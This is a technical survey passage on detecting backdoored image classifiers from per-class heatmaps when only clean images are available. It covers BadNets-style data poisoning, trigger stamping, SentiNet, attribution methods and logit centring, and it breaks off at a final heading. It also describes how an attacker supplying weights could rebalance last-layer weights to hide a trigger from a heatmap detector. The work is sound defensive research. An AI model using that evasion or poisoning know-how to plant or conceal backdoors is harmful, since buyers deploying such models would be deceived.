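# Detecting Backdoored Classifiers from Heatmaps of Their Outputs, Without Poisoned Samples

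## Backdoored classifiers and what an auditor has to work with

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary images correctly but returns a label chosen by an attacker whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Many authors call this hidden behaviour a trojan. The attacker plants it during training or by editing the model's weights. A buyer who tests the finished model on ordinary images sees good accuracy and no sign of the backdoor, so researchers have looked for tests that need no knowledge of the trigger. One family of tests uses heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributes to the score of a chosen class. The tester computes a heatmap for every class on ordinary images and checks whether one class is an outlier.

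The scores in question are simple objects. For each image the network computes one number per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Calvin University's teaching notes compare logits to skill scores, which softmax converts into chances of winning. Suppose a road-sign classifier gives an image the logits 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If only the "speed limit" logit changes, falling from 2 to 0, the probability of "stop" rises to 0.936 even though its logit is still 4. This dependence on the other classes is a reason to use logits rather than probabilities when explaining a single class.

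### Planting the backdoor

Many later studies build on the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in *BadNets* (2017). In their scenario, a user lacks the computing power to train a large network, so she either sends a description of it to an outside trainer and gets the weights back, or downloads a finished model. Before accepting the model, she measures its accuracy on images she has kept private. The attacker can alter the training in any way but cannot change the architecture she specified, so the backdoor must be in the weights.

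Poisoning the training data is enough to put it there. The attacker copies a fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, relabels them with the target class and trains the network on the enlarged set. Training then rewards the network both for labelling clean images correctly and for answering with the target class when the trigger is present. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, an early heatmap-based test, write the stamping step as

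x_b = x · (1 − m) + p · m

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that sets where the trigger goes. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the trigger is white, with brightness 1, then the pixel stays at 0.2 where m is 0 and becomes 1 where m is 1, as if a sticker covered it. With m at 0.1, the pixel becomes 0.28, a faint overlay that a person could easily miss.

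Some triggers do not fit the formula. *WaNet*, a later attack, warps the image slightly instead of pasting anything on it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) separates input-space triggers, such as a white patch, from feature-space triggers, which come from more complex transformations of the image. A trigger can also be made to work only on images of one source class, as in some models built to test detectors in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the builders put the same patch on training images of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the network had to learn the combination of patch and class.

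Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Images that already belong to the target class are best left out, since labeling them correctly would count as a success for the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor.

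### Why a clean test set misses it

Gu and colleagues backdoored classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they trained a model for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The models' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and some were slightly below it. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

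In their road-sign experiment, the network sorted US signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and the attacker wanted it to classify stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs.

| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb sticker | Flower sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
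| Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changes, except for a drop of about three points with the bomb trigger. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell in all three backdoored models, by twelve points in the worst case. With only one model per trigger, chance could explain part of that drop. Even if the backdoor caused it, the user could detect the drop only by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one without the backdoor, which she doesn't have. Without that comparison, 76% accuracy looks like a sign that the class is hard to classify. Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

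*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, had similar results. It trained 11,120 backdoored models and 60 clean ones, poisoning between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. Average clean accuracy nearly always fell by less than one point. For GoogLeNet, a common image network, on the 200-class set TinyImageNet, it fell from 70.07% to 70.02% at the lowest poisoning rate, which is less than the variation between repeated clean runs. The exception was the large network ResNet-152 on the same images, which lost about two points at the highest rate. These averages somewhat understate the accuracy lost to a working backdoor, because they include trigger sizes and positions for which the backdoor hardly worked. The BadNets figures don't have this problem because every attack there succeeded.

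The numbers come out this way because accuracy depends only on the model's outputs on the test images, and the backdoor changes its outputs on other images. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in the unaltered digits, so no clean test image could set off their trigger by accident, and adding more digits from the same source would not reveal the backdoor.

The user also cannot simply guess the trigger. A colour patch of three by three pixels has 27 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10^65 possible patches, not counting where each could be placed. Patches similar to the trigger may also activate the backdoor, so the search is easier than this count suggests. Trigger inversion, of which Neural Cleanse is the best-known example, uses optimisation to search for a small change that makes the classifier assign many inputs to one class.

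### What the auditor may hold

An auditor's other options depend on what she has access to, and published detectors differ widely in what they assume is available.

The poisoned training set is the most useful thing for an auditor to have, and at high poisoning rates it can make detection trivial. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes an attacker who relabels a fifth of the training data. With ten equally common classes, the target class keeps 8% of the data from its own clean images and gains 20% from the poisoned ones, so it ends up with 28%, and counting labels identifies it. Subtler poisoning is harder to find this way. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it. A bigger difficulty is that buyers seldom have the poisoned set at all. Even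 a user who supplied the training data has only the version she sent, because the attacker poisoned a copy. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training because of this lack of access.

An auditor with the weights can run the model on any input, read the logits and compute gradients, which measure how fast a logit changes as each pixel changes. Gradient-based heatmaps require this access. Several TrojAI teams also looked for evidence in the weights themselves, searching for statistical anomalies without running the model on any image. According to Reese and colleagues, this worked best on smaller models and when the auditor could compare the model with others already known to be clean or backdoored. Few auditors have such reference models. TrojAI built 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them with trojans.

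Clean samples are usually the easiest item for an auditor to get. For example, the buyer of a road-sign classifier can photograph road signs. A few dozen images are far too few to train a comparable model, but they are enough to see how the classifier responds. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes detecting poisoned models as analyzing their responses to clean inputs. Some recent methods need less. The defender in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) has no images and cannot see weights or gradients. She can only feed numbers into the model's head, the final part that turns internal features into logits, and read the logits. She may still find a backdoor, but she has no image to draw a heatmap on.

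Finally, some of the inputs that arrive once the model is in use may carry the trigger. Input-level detection decides whether a particular input does, and *TED++* (2025) compares it to a firewall around a deployed model. Model-level detection decides whether the model is backdoored before anyone relies on it, so it cannot examine the trigger in these inputs.

### A heatmap with the trigger in view

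*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) takes an incoming image and the model's prediction, and finds the part of the image responsible for that prediction. It uses Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse heatmap of the regions that raise a class's logit, and keeps the region where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. This region may include harmless parts of the scene, such as a face next to the trigger sticker. To exclude these, the detector runs the model on segments of the image to identify other classes the image might contain, then subtracts their heatmap regions from the first.

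The detector then pastes the suspect region onto a set of clean images, 100 in most of the experiments, and counts how many now get the answer the model gave for the original image. A trigger should have the same effect on different images, while a piece of an ordinary object mostly should not. However, a large piece of anything can change the answer by covering what was there. To check for this, the detector pastes random noise of the same shape onto the same images and records how confident the model remains. If the region changes the answer on many images but the noise leaves the model confident, the region is probably an attack. The cut-off comes from clean images alone, so the defender needs no example of a trigger beforehand.

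On a trojaned face-recognition model, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on 0.3% of benign images. On a BadNets road-sign model, it caught 85.0%, with false alarms on 13.1%. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the road-sign network's coarser heatmap, which causes the cut-out region to include parts of the scene unrelated to the attack more often. Large, partly transparent patches could stay below the detection threshold and still succeed about 90% of the time. Detecting triggers scattered over several places remained an open problem.

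SentiNet can stop a poisoned input before anything acts on the model's answer, so Huang and colleagues are a little unfair to it when they object that by the time a poisoned sample turns up it is too late. However, the check takes about two and a half seconds per image, which may be fast enough for a face scanner at a door but is too slow for a car approaching a junction. SentiNet also cannot help a buyer decide whether to install the model, because she has no poisoned sample to give it. Nor does an alarm prove that the model has a backdoor, since SentiNet also caught 98.5% of successful attacks on an honestly trained network, where the attacker had designed a patch to exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training.

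Without a poisoned sample, a heatmap cannot highlight the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, because the trigger is not in the image. Huang and colleagues proposed that a backdoored model's heatmaps still differ from those of a clean model, and NIST lists their method among the early work on inspecting models before deployment. The question is whether they were right that explanations of a model's outputs can reveal a backdoor, given the weights and a few clean samples.

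Detecting a backdoor from heatmaps without poisoned samples depends on several conditions, any of which could fail. The heatmap has to measure something definite about a class's score, and it has to reflect what the trained model computes. A trigger that is absent from the image must still leave a trace in the heatmap of its target class. That trace has to exceed the ordinary variation between classes, and the auditor must be able to distinguish it from the trace of a natural shortcut, a feature the model came to rely on without any attacker. The result must also be reliable enough for her to accept or reject a model based on it.

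## What a heatmap of a class score measures

The methods for computing a heatmap do not all measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, take the explained output to be the logit of a chosen class. They argue that every method makes assumptions about what it means for a pixel to matter, and that these assumptions affect the result. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the methods' rankings of features for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5. An auditor looking for a backdoor therefore needs to know what her method computes to interpret its heatmap.

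### The gradient heatmap

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier. There the logit of class c is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x⁰ its logit is approximately linear:

z_c(x) ≈ z_c(x⁰) + Σ_i w_i (x_i − x⁰_i), with w_i = ∂z_c/∂x_i at x⁰

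Each weight w_i is the derivative of the logit with respect to pixel i, and the gradient heatmap displays these weights. If w_i is 0.5, brightening pixel i by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, finds all the weights for one class in a single backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues displayed the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, the largest of the three channels' values. The resulting maps show how sensitive the logit is to each pixel but hide the direction, so a pixel that raises the logit when brightened looks the same as one that lowers it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) left these maps out of its comparison for that reason.

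The derivative describes the effect of a small change to a pixel, so it can be large even where the image is empty. In the BadNets experiments with backdoored digit classifiers, the corner that held the trigger was black in every clean image. Brightening that corner might still raise the target class's logit steeply, in which case a gradient heatmap of a clean image would be bright there.

### Four other attributions

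Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

R_i = x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the sums in two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so one more euro would earn more in the second investment. If the investor has 10,000 euros in the first and 100 in the second, multiplying each sum by its derivative gives 10,500 and 1,000, so most of the capital comes from the first. For a network, the product of a pixel's value and its derivative is only a rough estimate of what the pixel contributes to the class score compared with a black pixel.

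The estimate is poor where the logit has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so x gets no credit, although f would be 0 without it. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the actual image:

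R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the average derivative between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. For any network, the attributions add up to z_c(x) − z_c(x′), so the map divides the logit difference between the image and the baseline among the pixels. Computing one map takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, but the formula works equally well for a logit.

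Grad-CAM, which SentiNet uses to cut out suspect regions, works on the network's last convolutional layer. That layer holds a set of feature maps A^k, each recording on a coarse grid how strongly some pattern is present. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the logit's derivatives over each feature map, use the averages as weights, and keep the positive part of the weighted sum:

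a_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k a_k A^k_ij)

Here Z is the number of grid cells. The result shows which regions contain patterns that raise the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they likely belong to other classes. In the VGG networks they used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell spans 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A 3 by 3 pixel trigger is far smaller than one cell.

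Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With logits, the attribution of a patch S is

R_S = z_c(x) − z_c(x with S covered)

which is how far the logit drops when the patch disappears. In one of their photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face but leaving its ball visible changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". The size of the square matters a great deal: in an example by Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. Occlusion is also slow, since the network must run again for every position, and some methods of this kind take hours for one image.

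The choice among these methods can determine whether a heatmap shows a hidden trigger at all. In the digit images, if black is stored as 0, gradient times input is exactly zero in the trigger's corner for every class. Integrated gradients with a black baseline and occlusion with a black patch are also zero there, because they replace black with black. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, and a white baseline or patch would avoid it for integrated gradients and occlusion.

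### Explaining every class on the same image

Most heatmaps explain the class that the model predicted. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, published maps for the top-scoring class. On a clean image, a backdoor's target class is usually not the predicted one, so a detector has to explain every class. For the 43-class road sign classifier that Huang and colleagues tested, this takes 43 backward passes per image, and 42 of the resulting maps explain the logits of signs that are not in the image.

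Those 42 maps are hard to judge individually, because nobody knows where the evidence for "speed limit" should be in a picture of a stop sign. The auditor can check whether the map for "stop" highlights the sign, but can only compare the other maps with each other.

Maps of different classes on the same image often look alike. Selvaraju and colleagues found that two methods related to the gradient heatmap gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph, while Grad-CAM separated them. Grad-CAM separates similar classes less well. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a classifier of 200 bird species, using images on which the model gave its second choice a probability above 10%. The maps for the top two species differed mostly in intensity.

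*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022), the paper they were checking, offers a simple explanation: features that matter for one class may also matter for others. A beak, for example, raises the logits of many bird species. Eriksson and colleagues measured the effect by keeping only the regions marked as positive in the map for the classifier's second choice and blurring the rest. The second choice's share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46. When they used a map that subtracts the evidence for competing classes, it rose to 0.76. The ordinary logit map had evidently kept much that also supported the first choice.

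### Logits against probabilities

Huang and colleagues remove the softmax before computing their maps because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Simonyan and colleagues gave the same reason for using logits when they generated images to maximise a class's score. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear.

The derivative of a probability shows the problem exactly. Differentiating the softmax gives

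∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c (∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_r p_r ∂z_r/∂x_i)

*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on explainable classifiers, derives the same expression for proportional changes in a feature. The sum runs over all classes, so every class's logit affects the map. The earlier road sign had probabilities of 0.844 for "stop" and 0.114 for "speed limit". If a pixel affects only the "speed limit" logit, with a derivative of −1, the derivative of the "stop" probability is 0.844 × 0.114, or about 0.096. A probability heatmap for "stop" would therefore highlight that pixel even though it has no effect on the "stop" logit.

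When a prediction is confident, the top class has almost all the probability, so the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel for that class and its map fades out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, uses logits partly because of vanishing gradients. The maps of the other classes are also faint, because their factor p_c is close to zero. Rescaling would make them visible, but each would then show roughly the class's own gradient minus that of the top class. On a clean stop sign, the evidence for "stop" would appear with its sign reversed in the maps of the 42 other classes, including the backdoor's target.

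A single logit can also mislead, because the model's answer depends on how the logits compare. If the "stop" logit rises from 4 to 5 while "speed limit" rises from 2 to 4, the probability of "stop" falls from 0.844 to 0.721. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), another paper on language models, measures probabilities because a change in a logit may consist largely of a shift common to all outputs, which the softmax cancels.

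### The same predictions with different heatmaps

The common shift can differ from image to image, and then it changes the heatmaps. Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to every logit, so that z̃_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x). The probabilities become

p̃_c = exp(z_c + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(g) exp(z_c) / (exp(g) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_c

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the new model gives the same probabilities on every image. Its gradient heatmaps are different:

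∂z̃_c/∂x_i = ∂z_c/∂x_i + ∂g/∂x_i

Every class's map now has the gradient of g added to it, and that gradient can be any pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion have the same problem, because each adds its own attribution of g to every map.

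A classifier with two classes and a two-pixel input shows how misleading this can be. Pixel 1 lies on the road sign and pixel 2 in an empty corner. The original logits are 3x_1 for "stop" and x_1 for "speed limit", so the corner affects neither logit. Then someone adds g(x) = 5x_2 to both logits.

| | Original model | With 5x_2 added | Either model, mean logit subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" logit | 3x_1 | 3x_1 + 5x_2 | x_1 |
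| "Speed limit" logit | x_1 | x_1 + 5x_2 | −x_1 |
| "Stop" heatmap (pixel 1, pixel 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 5) | (1, 0) |
| "Speed limit" heatmap | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Probability of "stop" when x_1 = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the altered model, both heatmaps are brightest at the corner pixel, where one might expect a trigger, but changing that pixel never changes the probabilities.

Such a change is easy to make in a real network. The last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features, with one list of weights per class, so adding the same numbers to every list adds the same function to every logit. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two last layers that differ in just this way and therefore make identical predictions. They tested both on a grid of images from different classes. The share of a class's positive attribution that fell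 on the image of that class was 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other. They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which Ancona and colleagues show can reduce to gradient times input in networks built with ReLUs. Because Gairola and colleagues constructed the pair by hand, the results show how much a heatmap can change while predictions stay the same, but not how much it changes in ordinary training.

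Grad-CAM is affected too. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that raising the weight of one feature map equally for all classes brightens every class's heatmap wherever that feature is strong. Lowering the weight can turn positive contributions negative, and the ReLU then removes them from the heatmap.

An attacker who supplies the weights could use this freedom to hide a backdoor from a detector that compares raw logit maps. Suppose that in a model with ten classes, the derivative at the trigger's pixel is 4 for the target class and 0 for the other nine. The attacker subtracts half of the target class's last-layer weights from every class's weights, including the target's. The derivative is now 2 for the target and −2 for the rest. If the detector takes absolute values, all ten classes have the same value, 2, at that pixel. The backdoor still works, and the clean accuracy and architecture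 are unchanged.

If heatmaps can be this arbitrary, why do those of ordinary networks look sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test this, they trained image classifiers to make the implicit model better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least important and measured how well accuracy held up. As expected, maps from the improved network did better than those from the worsened one. They also did better than the standard network's own maps at finding pixels that the standard network didn't need, which casts some doubt on the view that a gradient map simply describes how its own network classifies.

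Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients. This advice is stronger than their derivation requires for backdoor detection, because an auditor who computes a map for every class can easily resolve the ambiguity.

### Subtracting the mean logit

With K classes, define the centred logit as

u_c(x) = z_c(x) − (1/K) Σ_j z_j(x)

Adding g to every logit also adds g to their mean, and the two cancel. Since log p_c is the logit minus a quantity common to all classes, centring the log-probabilities gives the same result:

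u_c(x) = log p_c(x) − (1/K) Σ_j log p_j(x)

The probabilities therefore determine the centred logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this identity to recover centred logits from services that publish only log-probabilities. Two models that give the same probabilities on all images have the same centred logits, so the gradient maps, integrated gradients and occlusion maps of those logits are also the same.

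For a gradient heatmap, centring means subtracting the average map over all classes from each class's map. The last column of the table shows that this removes the spurious corner for the two-pixel classifier. In the ten-class example, the derivatives at the trigger's pixel become 3.6 for the target and −0.4 for each other class, whether or not the attacker altered the last layer, so the target stands out again. An auditor who already has a map for every class only needs to compute the average, but she must subtract it before taking absolute values or clipping negative numbers, as NeuronInspect does.

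Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, apply the same subtraction to class maps related to Grad-CAM, whose cells add up to the logit. They prove that adding the same pattern to every class's map leaves the predictions unchanged, and that subtracting the average map removes the pattern. The guarantee is narrower than for gradients with respect to the pixels, because these maps also depend on the network's internal features, which can differ between networks with identical predictions.

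Changing the training loss removes the ambiguity. Gairola and colleagues recommend binary cross-entropy, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so adding the same amount to every logit changes the outputs. Oh and Noh add an extra final layer, trained this way, to a finished network and compute the heatmaps from it. This improved the heatmaps in most of their tests. They needed labelled training images, so an auditor with a few dozen clean samples would struggle to repeat the method.

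For honestly trained models, centring may make little difference. Eriksson and colleagues found that on the bird classifier, maps with the mean subtracted looked extremely similar to the originals. They attributed this to the small factor by which the method scales each of the other classes' maps. But subtracting the mean would remove a pattern shared by all the maps, however many classes there were, so the similarity suggests that this model had little of it. The standard training loss helps explain why. For each image, it changes the last-layer weights of class k in proportion to p_k minus 1 if k is the correct class, and to p_k otherwise, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. These amounts add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the class weights at its random starting value. Eriksson and colleagues trained with a form of gradient descent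 that keeps this property, apart from a penalty that shrinks the weights. Huang and colleagues used Adam and RMSprop, which scale the step for each weight separately and can change the average. An attacker who edits the weights after training can also change it.

Centring also brings back some of the dependence on other classes that using logits was meant to avoid. A centred logit can rise because the other logits fall, though each of them has a weight of only 1/K, whereas the top class dominates in a probability map. With two classes the dependence is total, because each centred map is the negative of the other, as in the table. Their absolute values are therefore the same, and comparing those values cannot show which class is the target.

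Centring also doesn't help when an alteration changes the predictions slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to a model's loss changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as m times ε. With ε at 0.001 and m at 10,000, the predictions would hardly change, but a derivative could change by 10. If the ripple is in a logit, an occlusion map of that logit changes by no more than 0.002, because occlusion takes the difference between two values of the logit rather than its slope.

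## Why a dormant trigger can leave a trace on clean images, and when it need not

The auditor has only clean images, none of which contains the trigger. There is still reason to expect a trace, because the backdoor lies in the network's weights, and the network applies the same weights to every image.

### A strong path to one logit

A backdoor has to connect the trigger's pixels strongly to the target class. Suppose the target's logit on a clean image is 5 below that of the correct class. A nine-pixel trigger must close that gap alone, whereas an ordinary feature, such as the outline of a road sign, can affect the logits through hundreds of pixels.

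A short calculation shows how strong the connection must be. Let d be the gap between the two logits on the clean image, and let the trigger change k pixels by at most h each. Now move the image in a straight line from its clean version to its triggered version. Along the way, the difference between the two logits must change by more than d. This change is the sum, over the trigger's pixels, of each pixel's change times its average derivative. The average size of these derivatives must therefore exceed

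d / (k · h)

For a grey image and a gap of 5, this gives:

| Trigger | Pixels changed | Largest change per pixel | Average slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 9 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Faint overlay on a 32 by 32 image | 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Small patches need steep slopes, so they should be the easiest triggers to find. A faint overlay can change the classifier's answer with slopes that would hardly stand out at any one pixel. Either trigger may work partly by lowering the correct class's logit, and that part of the change would appear in the correct class's heatmap instead of the target's.

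The calculation guarantees only that the slope is steep somewhere on the line between the clean image and the triggered one. The auditor computes her heatmap at the clean image, where the slope may be zero.

### When the path is switched off

Take an image of four pixels and a target class with the logit

z = x_1 + 5·ReLU(x_4 − 0.5)

Pixel 1 carries ordinary evidence for the class, and pixel 4 is the trigger. On a clean image x_4 is 0.1, so the ReLU receives −0.4, and its output and derivative are both 0. The gradient heatmap therefore has a 1 at pixel 1 and a 0 at pixel 4, although raising x_4 to 1 would add 2.5 to the logit. Deleting the trigger term from the formula would leave this heatmap unchanged.

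Real ReLU networks can behave the same way because, as *SmoothHess* (2023) notes, they are piecewise linear. The gradient at an image describes only the linear piece that contains the image. If the trigger's path is inactive throughout that piece, the gradient contains no information about it.

The result changes if the unit switches on gradually. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU:

s(u) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βu))

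β sets how sharply softplus bends, and *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that softplus approaches the ReLU as β grows without limit. The derivative of softplus is 1/(1 + exp(−βu)). With β at 5 and u at −0.4, this is 0.119, and multiplying by the weight of 5 gives a gradient of about 0.60 on pixel 4. The trigger is now plainly visible next to the gradient of 1 at pixel 1, but the backdoor itself has barely changed, since raising x_4 from 0.1 to 1 adds 2.45 to the logit instead of 2.5.

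Raising the sharpness β from 5 to 20 cuts the gradient on pixel 4 from 0.60 to 0.0017. Depth also weakens the trace. At β = 5, two such units in a row, each passing on 0.119 of the slope, would reduce the gradient to about 0.07. A gradient heatmap therefore shows only paths that are at least partly active on clean images.

It is hard to predict how active a trigger's path will be in a trained network. When a ReLU unit is off for a training image, that image contributes no gradient to the unit's incoming weights. If clean images accidentally activate the trigger's unit, training will reduce its response to them, but only until it stops responding. After that, the unit's input on clean images may stay just below the threshold or far below it, depending on the triggered samples and on changes in earlier layers.

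### What occlusion and averaging add

The attribution methods differ in how far they move away from the clean image. In the toy model with an ordinary ReLU and x_4 at 0.1, they give the trigger's pixel the following values.

| Method | Attribution of pixel 4 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −2.5 |
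| Occlusion with black or mid-grey | 0 |
| Occlusion with white | −2.5 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies (standard deviation 0.36) | 0.68 |

Occluding the pixel with white works because white is close to the trigger. The logit rises when the patch covers the pixel, so the attribution is negative. An auditor who clips negative values would erase this trace. Black and mid-grey patches never raise x_4 above 0.5. Occlusion can therefore reveal a path that is completely off on clean images, but only if the patch switches it on. If the trigger is a bright pixel beside a dark one, a white square over both may not switch the path on.

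Adding noise depends less on chance. *SmoothGrad* (2017) computes the gradient on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and averages the results. It does this because the derivative may fluctuate sharply over tiny changes in the image, which makes a local average more meaningful than its value at one point. In the toy model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.36 lifts x_4 above 0.5 in about one copy in seven. The derivative is 5 in those copies and 0 in the rest, which gives the average of 0.68.

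This is close to the 0.60 from softplus, as expected. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reports that, in a network with one hidden layer, replacing ReLU with softplus gives nearly the same heatmap as averaging over noise if the sharpness is well chosen. An auditor can make this replacement after training, just to compute the heatmaps. The drawback of both techniques is that they also open every harmless path that was off, and a network has many.

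Averaging over many clean images helps only if some of them partly activate the path. Suppose x_4 exceeds 0.5 in 5% of ordinary images. The average gradient on pixel 4 is then 0.25, compared with 1 on pixel 1. If an auditor has 30 images, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of them activates the path. In the BadNets digits, the trigger's corner was black in every image, so averaging over more digits would not activate a path that needs a bright pixel there.

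Averaging across classes can weaken a trace. Some TrojAI triggers work only on images of one source class, so the path requires both the patch and the class. Suppose the toy model's trigger unit receives x_4 + s − 1.5, where s is 1 for the source class and 0 otherwise. On source-class images it receives −0.4 as before, and the softplus gradient is 0.60. On other images it receives −1.4, and the gradient is 0.005. Averaging over ten equally common classes gives a gradient of about 0.06, so the auditor should also check each class's average separately.

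### Single pixels and separate neurons

In a real network, a path from a single pixel can be strong enough to activate the backdoor on most triggered images. Using *TrojanZoo*, their platform for comparing attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained backdoored models with a one-pixel trigger and allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most five points. An attack whose trigger imitates a reflection succeeded on 77.7% of triggered images, and one that optimises the trigger and the model together succeeded on 99.7%. They conclude that backdoored models often have a single-pixel change that works across inputs, while clean models do not.

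The pixel in these experiments was the trigger planted during training, so the result shows that a network can learn a very steep path from one pixel to one class, as the BadNets digit models also did. It doesn't show that a model backdoored with a larger patch has a single-pixel weakness, or that the path is active when the pixel has its ordinary value.

Another of their measurements bears directly on that last point. They took the most active neurons in the network's second-to-last layer for clean images and again for triggered images, and computed

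1 − (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in either set)

The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share no neurons. It was 0.03 for benign models and between 0.54 and 0.65 for models backdoored by six different attacks. For the BadNets models it was 0.59, so about 58% of the most active neurons were the same with and without the trigger. The trigger relied heavily on neurons that were not among the most active on clean images. These neurons may still have been weakly active, so we cannot tell from this measurement whether a gradient heatmap would miss them.

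Fine-pruning gives a stronger hint. This method for cleaning models deletes neurons that clean images seldom activate, then briefly retrains the network on clean data. It cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 93.3% to about 10%, roughly chance level for ten classes, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Much of that backdoor apparently relied on neurons that were rarely active on clean images, though the retraining may account for part of the drop. Two other attacks still had success rates above 70% after fine-pruning. Pang and colleagues explain that these attacks optimise over all the neurons, so their backdoors depend less on the rarely used ones.

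BadNets is the simplest attack and the one most detectors are built to catch, but its path seems to be among the less active ones on clean images, which is awkward for the heatmap test. The two attacks that survived pruning may leave paths that are more active, which could make them easier to see in a gradient. But those paths would share neurons with ordinary features, so their trace could be harder to distinguish from ordinary evidence for the class.

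### Drawing the trigger out of clean images

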